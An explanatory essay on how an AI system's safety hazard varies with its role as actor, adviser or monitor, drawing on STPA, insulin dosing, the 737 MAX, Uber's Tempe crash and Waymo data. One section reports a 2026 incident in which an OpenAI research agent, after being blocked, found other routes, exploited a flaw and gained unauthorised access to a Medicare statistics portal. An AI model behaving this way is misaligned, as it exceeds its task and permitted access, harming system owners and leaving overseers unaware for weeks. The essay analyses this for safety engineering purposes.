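# Does an AI system's hazard depend on whether it acts, advises or monitors?

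## Hazards, control loops and the three roles

AI in hospitals, power stations and aircraft has broadly three roles. It operates equipment, recommends a decision to a person, or checks what people and other machines do. Engineers and regulators care about the role because it determines what can prevent a software mistake from injuring someone. System safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems, grew out of the missile programmes of the 1950s, as Wears and Leveson recount in *Safeware*, an introduction to safety-critical computing for health-care readers. The field's vocabulary is much older than modern AI but applies to it with little change.

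A hospital could use one model in three ways to help dose insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. The model calculates a rate in units per hour from a patient's weight, kidney function, recent meals and glucose. The hospital could connect the model to an infusion pump, so that a new rate changes the flow into the patient's vein within seconds. It could show the rate to a doctor, who decides whether to order it. Or the doctor could write the order unaided, and the model could compare that order with its own rate and raise an alarm when the two are far apart.

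Suppose the model makes the same arithmetic error in each role, and a slipped decimal point turns 1 unit per hour into 10. If the model controls the pump, the patient gets 10. If it advises a doctor, the doctor sees 10 on a screen and has to accept it before the patient gets that dose. If it checks the doctor's orders, the error leads to an alarm on a correct order for 1 unit, or to no alarm when the doctor has mistakenly ordered 10.

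### Hazard, harm and risk

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, and the most important one here is harm to a patient. Safety engineers using this definition would not call the slipped decimal point a hazard. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, while the wind and the distance to the nearest city determine whether anyone dies. The plant's engineers have some control over the release but none over the wind.

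On the ward, the hazard is that a patient receives more insulin than the body needs, or less. Whether this causes harm depends on how frail the patient is and when they last ate. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a case study of a syringe driver, reproduces a list of hazardous situations for a generic insulin pump. The list starts with overdose and underdose, and also includes electric shock, excess heat and infection. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) uses the same first two hazards for devices that combine a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and a pump. Neither paper includes the cause in its description of an overdose.

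Leveson and Thomas treat "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" as possible causes of hazards. An analyst who lists them as hazards will overlook other causes of the same hazardous state. By this rule, a tenfold error in a model's output is also a cause. Wears and Leveson write that computers "do not present hazards directly". The same software can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

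Some papers use "hazard" differently, though. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) gives software that produces faulty information as an example of a hazard. The disagreement is mostly about where the system ends. If the system is only the software, bad advice is a hazardous state, but if it is the whole ward, bad advice is a cause of one. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. A hospital that is choosing a role for its model controls the ward's procedures as well as the software, so the wider boundary is the right one here. It then makes little sense to ask whether the model "is hazardous", but one can ask how much it contributes to hazard, either by making the hazardous state more likely or by making it harder to leave.

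Risk brings in likelihood. In its commonest sense it is the probability of a loss multiplied by the size of the loss. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, prefer a definition in line with the ISO 31000 standard on risk management, on which risk is uncertainty in achieving control of a hazard. For comparing roles the older sense is handier, because it comes apart into pieces. For harm that begins with an error by the model, roughly:

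P(harm) = P(error) × P(hazard | error) × P(harm | hazard)

The vertical bar means "given". Moving the model from the pump to the doctor's screen does not change the first term, and an overdose is just as harmful when a doctor has approved it. The move changes the middle term, which depends on the barriers between the error and the patient. A barrier is anything that can stop an error before it does harm, such as a reviewer, a maximum rate built into the pump, or a delay long enough for another blood test.

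Wears and Leveson describe a night when barriers worked. After an incomplete database repair at a large hospital, the pharmacy computer produced wrong medication lists for patients throughout the building, and the drug carts were filled from those lists and sent to the wards. A nurse noticed drugs that nobody had ordered. Staff sent all the carts back and rebuilt the deliveries by hand from the previous day's printouts and the handwritten orders. As far as anyone knows, no patient was seriously harmed. One reason was that ordering and dispensing did not share the same flawed system, so staff still had uncorrupted records to work from.

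The fault that causes a hazard can also disable the barrier against it. In a 2013 aircraft battery incident that Leveson and Thomas recount, a battery malfunction produced smoke and also cut power to the ventilation meant to clear it.

### The control loop

System safety models a system as a control loop, which helps show where each role puts the AI. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. Leveson and Thomas divide the controller into a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is what the controller currently takes to be true of the process, and the control algorithm is the rule that uses this model to determine a command.

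For the insulin model attached to a pump, the process is the patient's metabolism. The process model is an estimate of the patient's glucose level, whether it is rising or falling, and how much earlier insulin is still active. The algorithm uses these estimates to set an insulin rate, the pump delivers it, and a glucose sensor closes the loop. When a doctor is in charge, the loop has the same structure, but the process model is the doctor's mental picture of the patient and the algorithm is training and hospital protocol.

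Such a loop can go wrong even when every part is working. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the touchdown sensors on them produced false signals. The software had no requirement to ignore these signals, so it shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The process model registered a landing, and the algorithm did what it should do on landing. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that an AI system can likewise operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

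Control loops can also be stacked in levels. A hospital's managers set policies for doctors, doctors give orders, and pumps carry them out, with feedback running back up at each level. In a diagram of these loops, a line of command means that one party can instruct another, not that the other will obey. Analysts therefore have to consider what happens when an instruction is wrong, doesn't reach its recipient, or is refused.

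### Four steps from losses to causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the method that the handbook teaches. It works backwards from the outcomes that nobody wants.

**Losses and hazards.** In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to the US Department of Veterans Affairs' clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians alerts, reminders and recommendations. The first loss they list is the death or serious injury of a patient; another is staff burnout. The first hazard they list is that a patient receives care below an acceptable standard.

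The analysts draw the control structure as stacked loops, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In the Veterans Affairs study, the diagram starts at the top with the software vendor and the clinical councils that request new rules, followed by the IT team that writes the rules, then clinicians, the software and the patient.

**Unsafe control actions.** For every command the analysts ask in what context it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways for this to happen, which they describe as provably complete. For the insulin pump they look like this:

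| Way of being unsafe | Pump example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | Glucose has dropped below the safe range and the controller does not stop the infusion | Too much insulin |
| The command is wrong for the context | The controller lowers the rate while glucose is high and still rising | Too little insulin |
| The command is too early, too late or out of order | The controller raises the rate for a meal an hour before the food arrives | Too much insulin |
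| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The controller holds a high rate after glucose has returned to target | Too much insulin |

An order of the wrong size, such as the tenfold dose, belongs in the second row. Context does most of the work in all four. A command that was unsafe in every context would never have made it into the design. The 2021 artificial-pancreas study writes the context out formally. With BG for blood glucose and IOB for "insulin on board" (the part of earlier doses still active), its version of the second row is:

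BG > target, dBG/dt > 0, IOB < β₁, dIOB/dt < 0, command = decrease insulin → too little insulin

Here β₁ is a threshold on the active insulin. The same command with glucose low and falling would be just what the patient needed.

**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to identify why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect. Thomas and colleagues sort the causes into four classes, all of which apply to the pump. The controller may compute a bad dose from good information. The feedback may be wrong, as when a glucose sensor reads high. A correct command may never reach the pump. Or the pump may receive the command but deliver nothing because a line is blocked.

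*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies the method to a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error) that sets the amount and timing of insulin on a pump, which is almost exactly the first of the hospital's three arrangements. The paper finds 17 unsafe control actions, mainly variations on too much or too little insulin, and relates them to poor coordination among agent, pump and sensor and to the lack of a human in the loop.

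STPA is a worst-case method and gives no probabilities, and both limits matter for comparing roles. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might not work. They also doubt that software and people fail at random the way metal parts do. Their doubt has some merit, since a dosing program that misreads ".5" will misread it every time, and chance only affects whether somebody types it. Still, without probabilities, STPA can show where a doctor's review sits between the model and the patient but not how often the review succeeds. Mascherona and colleagues treat STPA and probabilistic analysis as complements in nuclear engineering. They use STPA to find the causes, then add a probabilistic analysis where somebody has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

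The results also depend on the analyst. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out that analysts use judgement to draw the boundary and decide what counts as a controller, and that two teams with the same documents would plausibly produce different lists of hazards. This matters most for an advising AI, because an analyst who counts as controllers only things that touch the patient will leave it out.

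### Where the AI sits in each role

**Acting AI** changes the world without a person having to approve its output first. The model is the controller, and the doctor moves up a level, to set a target range for glucose and watch. The pump may still refuse rates above a limit, and a nurse can switch the model off. Acting systems therefore differ a good deal in control authority, which is how much a system can do before a person or an independent device can stop it. A model that may adjust the rate by a tenth each hour has much less control authority than one that may set any rate at any time.

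**Advising AI** produces a recommendation that a person must adopt before anything happens. When a doctor uses such a system, the doctor is the controller, and the model's output helps shape the doctor's understanding of the patient. Leveson and Thomas hold that influence alone is not control: a high-temperature signal may cause a controller to start a fan, but it is still feedback. The Veterans Affairs study treats recommendations as both information and control actions. Its diagram sends them up to clinicians alongside the medical history, while its tables list "recommend dosage" among the software's own control actions, which is unsafe if the dose comes out wrong when a user types a decimal without a leading zero. According to the handbook, such choices seldom alter the result, because a scenario missed in STPA's third step turns up among the feedback problems in the fourth. STPA therefore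 applies to an advising AI however its recommendations are classified.

The doctor adds a barrier, and its strength depends on whether the doctor has another way to know the right dose. A doctor who has just examined the patient and has dosed insulin for years can see that 10 is absurd. A doctor covering an unfamiliar ward, with only the screen to go on, may approve the number without being able to check it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output too readily, can weaken the review even when the doctor knows enough to catch the error.

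**Monitoring AI** checks the work of a person or machine and raises an alarm, filters items or blocks an action. A block takes effect at once, but an alarm has no effect until someone responds. When the monitor doesn't intervene, the doctor's order goes ahead, so harm by this route requires an error by the doctor and then one by the model. In the formula above, P(error) is now the probability that the doctor makes an error, and the model's failure to notice it is part of the middle term.

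*The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loss scenario. A clinician orders two drugs in one session that are dangerous together. The software checks each new drug against those already active in the patient's chart, but not against the other new drug, so no alert appears even though the system has all the data it needs.

A monitor that can block commands is closer to an acting AI than its name suggests, since no person approves the block. It cannot issue commands, but blocking one can itself be an unsafe control action. One example in the Veterans Affairs study is a hard stop, a block that the clinician cannot simply click past, on a treatment the patient needs. In aviation, a block by software without AI contributed to an accident in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in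 the air, so software keeps them locked until sensors indicate that the wheels are bearing weight. A Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the sensors did not register the landing. The pilots, expecting the reversers to open as usual, applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

### Systems that mix roles

Few real products have only one role. The Veterans Affairs software recommends doses, raises alerts, suppresses alerts and imposes hard stops, all from one set of rules. The IT team in turn controls the software by adding, changing and removing those rules. Barrett and colleagues note that AI can be both controller and controlled process within a single system. Assigning a role to each function is safer than assigning one to the whole product, because software labelled "decision support" may still be able to block an order.

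Roles can also change from minute to minute. Mascherona and colleagues describe five levels of automation for reactors: manual control, decision support, shared control, supervised machine control and full machine control. At the shared and supervised levels, control passes back and forth between operator and machine, and they regard the handover as a major hazard. The unsafe control actions they list include an operator taking over without knowing the reactor's current state and a machine signalling too late that it needs help. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a US plant, an incomplete transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control in 2010 let reactor power climb too high within about 40 seconds.

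## AI that acts directly

When an AI acts directly, an error such as the insulin model's tenfold dose immediately becomes a command. Because no one has to approve the dose first, only other safeguards can stop it, such as a maximum rate in the pump or a nurse who happens to test the patient's blood.

The error also tends to repeat, because a controller recalculates every few minutes and issues the same wrong command each time if the cause is still there. Conventional software repeated an error in this way in 2012 at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. Technicians had loaded new code onto seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that kept sending orders without registering that the market had already filled them. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, 212 customer orders became about 4 million trades in 45 minutes,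 and Knight lost more than $460 million. Staff trying to stop the losses removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse.

Every copy of a system also shares its errors. In December 2023, two driverless cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars predicted its path wrongly in the same way. Shared errors can cause many failures at once, even when the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 drug pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous error on a given day. If the errors are independent, the group should expect about one a day. If they all come from one flaw that a rare condition sets off, all 1,000 pumps fail together about once every three years, and staff who can treat one overdose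 a day can't treat 1,000 in an afternoon.

Repairs can be copied across a fleet too, and Waymo updated all of its cars within weeks. But updates can fail. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, kept recording Waymo cars passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent this, and the company recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars.

### Time to intervene

A person can still stop an acting AI if there is time. The time to intervene is what remains after subtracting everything the person has to do first:

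time to intervene = time from error to harm − (time to notice + time to understand + time to respond)

Suppose a patient on the wrong insulin rate reaches a dangerously low glucose level after 90 minutes. With hourly blood tests, a nurse needs up to 60 minutes to notice the fall, perhaps 10 to work out that the pump caused it and not a missed meal, and 5 to stop the pump and give glucose. That leaves 15 minutes to spare in the worst case. With a test every four hours, even a very good nurse could be up to 165 minutes too late.

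The time to harm depends mostly on physics or biology, so designers can do little to change it. The three human terms depend on displays, training and workload, so designers have to estimate them. In the three crashes below, the estimates were wrong or nobody had made sure that the conditions they relied on were in place.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both a flight-control function called MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules rather than rules learned from data. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to raise the nose further when it was already high, which can bring an aircraft close to a stall, where the wings lose lift. MCAS countered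 this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail.

MCAS relied on one sensor, a vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found the Lion Air aircraft had a badly calibrated replacement sensor. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A second vane on the other side of the nose gave a correct reading throughout, but MCAS did not compare the two.

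Each activation could move the stabiliser for about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it and trim the nose back up with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS read the faulty sensor again and activated again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The nose-down tilt built up until the aircraft dived into the sea.

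Boeing had considered unintended activation during the design and rated it "major", two grades below "catastrophic". KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, devotes a chapter to the assumptions about pilots behind that rating. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and Boeing had not examined what repeated activations would do, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. A 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transport committee describes a warning from 2012, when a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

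The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined why the assumption failed, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) mainly criticises the tests. Boeing's simulator sessions reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it in flight, so the test pilots never faced the alarms that such a failure sets off. The Ethiopian crew faced all of them at once, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit". NTSB also noted that FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' reactions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts together.

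In terms of the formula, the pilots noticed quickly that the nose was dropping but took longer to understand why, because the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off misleading warnings about speed and altitude. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor too, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the air loads. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

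Much of this applies to AI, since any acting system can depend on a single input, repeat a command that a person has just reversed, or have a safety case that rests on an untested guess about how people will react. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous systems do not overturn established safety principles such as removing single points of failure. But failures in a learned model are harder to diagnose. Investigators could read MCAS's rules and see that it had followed them using a bad sensor reading. A learned model can issue a bad command from good sensor data, and there may be no line of code that explains why.

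### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver was behind the wheel. The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

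| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, finds that it can no longer steer around her, and begins a one-second hold on emergency action |
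| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

McDermid and colleagues divide the operation of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The sensors on Uber's car worked, and the failure began with understanding. The software recognised pedestrians only near crossings, so it had no suitable category for a woman walking across the middle of a road. Each time it changed her category, it also discarded the record of where she had been, and without that record it could not predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

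Uber added the one-second hold because it worried that its system would brake hard for things that were not there. The hold suppressed emergency braking while the software checked the danger or the driver took over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system would sound an alert and slow gradually. At 43 miles per hour, the car covered about 23 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. A hard stop on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, would have taken about 26 metres. If the car had braked that hard, it would still have hit her, but at roughly 15 miles per hour instead of 39, ignoring the moment that brakes take to build up pressure.

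Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the experimental system was in control, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, whose task was to watch the road and the system, be ready to take over at any moment, and record events on a screen. Until a few months earlier, Uber had put two people in each car. The driver spent about a third of the trip looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The system's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react, but the road ahead had been visible for much longer. The NTSB concluded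 that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her more slowly.

A driver watching the road had time to intervene, but the alert came too late for one who waited for it, so Uber's design depended on the driver watching the road. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. It also criticised the company for doing little about complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when a machine usually works well. Hiring a more conscientious driver might have saved Herzberg, but a safeguard is unreliable if it depends on someone watching a machine work correctly for hours.

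### When people are too slow

If harm would occur before even an alert person could intervene, requiring human approval would guarantee it. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react to a stopped car travels 20 metres before touching the brake. Automatic emergency braking is designed to start braking before the driver can.

In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Cicchino, a researcher at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with only a warning had 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking had 50% fewer, and 56% fewer such crashes that injured someone. Drivers had often paid extra for the equipment and may have been more careful to begin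 with, which would exaggerate the benefit of both systems but is less likely to explain the difference between them. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, later found that automatic braking reduced these crashes by 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

Braking for no reason is the opposite error. In 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden braking with nothing ahead. A designer has to choose how sure the software must be before it brakes. If p is the probability that the danger is real, braking is worthwhile when:

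p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × harm from needless braking

If a crash is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p, the probability of a crash if it doesn't brake, is above about 2%. Needless braking can itself cause a crash when another car is close behind, so the ratio depends on traffic and speed. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system was in effect set to do nothing for one second, however high p was.

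Flying a working aircraft into the ground has caused about three quarters of pilot deaths in US Air Force F-16 fighters. A warning to pull up is no use to a pilot who is unconscious after a hard turn, and of limited use to one who has lost track of which way is up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in F-16s since 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out and was diving faster than sound.

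The Air Force credits the system with saving about a dozen aircraft and their pilots. There is no control group, so somebody has to judge in each case that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is easy when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The system is designed to act late so that it does not interfere with ordinary low flying, and the pilot can override it.

Both systems do one thing for a few seconds, when doing nothing would probably be worse. MCAS also seemed to be a narrow function that would rarely act, but it needed less evidence to activate and could do so repeatedly.

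### Driverless cars

A driverless car acts all the time, so its results are more relevant to broad control authority. The best evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the cars' first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on similar roads in the same cities, mainly Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Most of the team were Waymo employees. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. By September 2025 the company's published record covered 127 million miles and showed about 90% fewer serious crashes.

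The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Serious crashes are rare. The 95% confidence interval around the 85% figure runs from 39% to 99%, so the benefit is very probably real but its size is uncertain.
- Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo must report almost all of its own. Researchers correct for this with an estimate, and the correction matters most for minor injuries.
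- The human group includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. It shows what Waymo's cars replace on average, not how they compare with a sober driver in a new car.
- Waymo chooses where and when it operates. The 56.7 million miles exclude motorways and contain very little snow.

Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, addressed part of the third problem by using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than even recent car models with driver-assistance features. Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

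Some of the advantage comes from faster reactions. In January 2026 a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit the child after braking from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo's own model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The estimate does not address whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph there.

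The figures cover only one company, so they don't establish how driverless cars perform in general. In October 2023 a car run by a rival company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had just thrown into its path. The car stopped, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and then pulled over to the kerb, as its designers intended after a crash. The pedestrian was underneath the car, which dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the cautious choice, but a human driver would probably have got out to look.

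### Agents that act through networks

Pumps, aircraft and cars obviously act, because they move things. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in a series of steps, may only send text to other computers. An incident in June 2026 is a test case for whether the definition of an acting AI covers them.

In a *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had told an internal model to use the internet to research public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, the agent tried other routes and gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, and that it had first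 tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

In its email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in.

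By the definition used here, the agent was acting each time it sent a request, because the request took effect on a computer without a person approving it first. One request created a file. The agent's assignment was at most to advise, since somebody wanted information about health spending and would have decided what to do with it. Even an ordinary web search is an action in this sense, though one with very little control authority. An agent's authority depends on what other computers will let it do. Because the portal had a flaw, this agent could do far more than OpenAI's researchers had asked for or Services Australia had meant to allow.

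The time to intervene also looks different. The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 in the morning, Australian eastern time, on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the message about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, according to Information Age. People notice an aircraft crash immediately, but this intrusion left the portal running normally, and almost all of the delay was in noticing and reporting it. If the agent had been trying to delete or sell what it found, no one would have been in a position to stop it.

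The damage seems to have been small. The portal held non-sensitive statistics, and Australia's Prime Minister said there was no evidence that any individual had been affected. The incident shows that an agent can exceed its task and go unnoticed for weeks, but it is weak evidence about how often this leads to serious harm.

### From the user to the designer and tester

McDermid and colleagues explain that people who develop an autonomous system transfer decisions to the machine, including the countless details that a person driving from York to London would settle along the way. Somebody has to decide in advance how a car should treat a pedestrian away from a crossing, or what MCAS should do when a pilot has just reversed its command. If nobody does, the software will still do something. McDermid and colleagues also expect designers to plan for situations outside the conditions the system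 was built for, because handing control back to a person may be impracticable or unethical in those situations.

When an AI system acts directly, testers take over some of the checking that users used to do. A doctor who approves each dose can catch an absurd one before the patient receives it. Without that approval, someone has to find the absurd dose before the hospital connects the pump. The trials must also be run under realistic conditions with the people who will supervise the system. Boeing's simulator sessions left out the alarms, so they did not reproduce the conditions that mattered.

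Those who contribute to a harm are not always blamed for it. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of responsibility. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a job, causal responsibility is having contributed to the outcome, legal responsibility is liability to punishment or compensation, and moral responsibility is deserving blame or praise. In Tempe, both Uber and the driver neglected their duties and contributed to the death. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

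Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for outputs that they did not create and may not understand. The term only partly fits the Tempe driver, who chose to watch a television show but had no say in the one-second hold, the disabled Volvo brakes or the loss of her colleague. Ryan and colleagues also explain that developers are hard to hold to account because many people and suppliers contribute to a machine-learning system, and because engineers have not agreed on what counts as good practice, which makes it hard to show that anyone fell short of it. They propose writing down who is responsible for which decision during development, before anything goes wrong.

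No separate operator was involved in the Medicare incident. OpenAI had built the agent, set its task and run it, but it is still unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports. The government plans a regulator that could fine developers of the most advanced models, along with standards for security throughout development and rapid reporting of incidents. It has also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), these include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Depending on how Parliament words the offence, prosecutors might need to show only that a company had not taken adequate steps to stop its agent, not that anyone intended the intrusion.

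## AI that advises a human decision-maker

When the insulin model advises a doctor, its tenfold error harms the patient only if the doctor orders the dose, the pump accepts the order, and nobody tests the patient's blood in time.

The doctor can also turn down good advice. If the model correctly recommends 1 unit and the doctor misreads the chart and orders 10 anyway, the patient gets the same overdose. Counting both paths, the probability of a wrong dose reaching the patient is roughly:

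P(hazard) = [e × a + (1 − e) × h × r] × b

Here e is the probability that the model is wrong, a is the probability that the doctor adopts a wrong recommendation, and h is the probability that the doctor's own judgement is wrong. A doctor who is wrong rejects correct advice with probability r, and every later barrier misses the error with probability b.

Human review makes a model's output safer only if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. Suppose a dosing model is wrong on 20 doses in 1,000, a doctor working alone is wrong on 50, and there are no later safeguards. If the model controls the pump directly, patients receive 20 wrong doses. If it only advises, and the doctor corrects half of its errors, 10 remain. But the doctor alone would also have been wrong on about 49 of the 980 doses the model got right. If the doctor overrides the model in a fifth of those cases, that adds about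 10 errors, for a total of about 20. Patients are then much better off than with the doctor alone, but no better off than with the model alone.

Experiments in several fields have measured how often people accept wrong advice. Much of the variation comes from the conditions in which they work.

### What makes a reviewer a working barrier

To stop a wrong recommendation, a reviewer needs time, the skill to judge it, access to the evidence behind it, the authority to refuse it, and no penalty for refusing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives a similar list and adds that the reviewer must have self-control and suitable intentions. A reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't care will let errors through even in good working conditions.

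The easiest condition to check is how much time the human spends on each decision. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had flagged the requests, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered routine claims and did not deny anyone care, since it took place after treatment. Even so, nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the program was in effect making the decisions.

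Skill can disappear gradually. A doctor who trained on a ward where the model always supplied the rate may never have learned what a normal rate looks like, and the hospital would have no reason to notice until the model made a mistake.

The reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the model. A written explanation helps if it cites something the doctor can look up, such as a kidney test result. But if the model has misread the patient's weight, its explanation will probably contain the same wrong weight and seem consistent. How US rules treat clinical decision support software depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

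A hospital can unintentionally take away a doctor's authority to overrule an AI system. If a junior doctor has to wake a consultant to depart from the dose the system recommends, the doctor will accept many recommendations at three in the morning that they would have rejected at noon.

Penalties work in a similar way. STAT, a US health news site, reported in 2023 that managers at a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted. Staff who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that it used the algorithm as a guide and not to decide what it would pay for. Smaller penalties, such as having to fill in a form each time they reject a recommendation, are more common. Doctors may also face more blame for harming a patient if they overruled the model, because they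 have to defend the decision alone and can't point to the model's advice.

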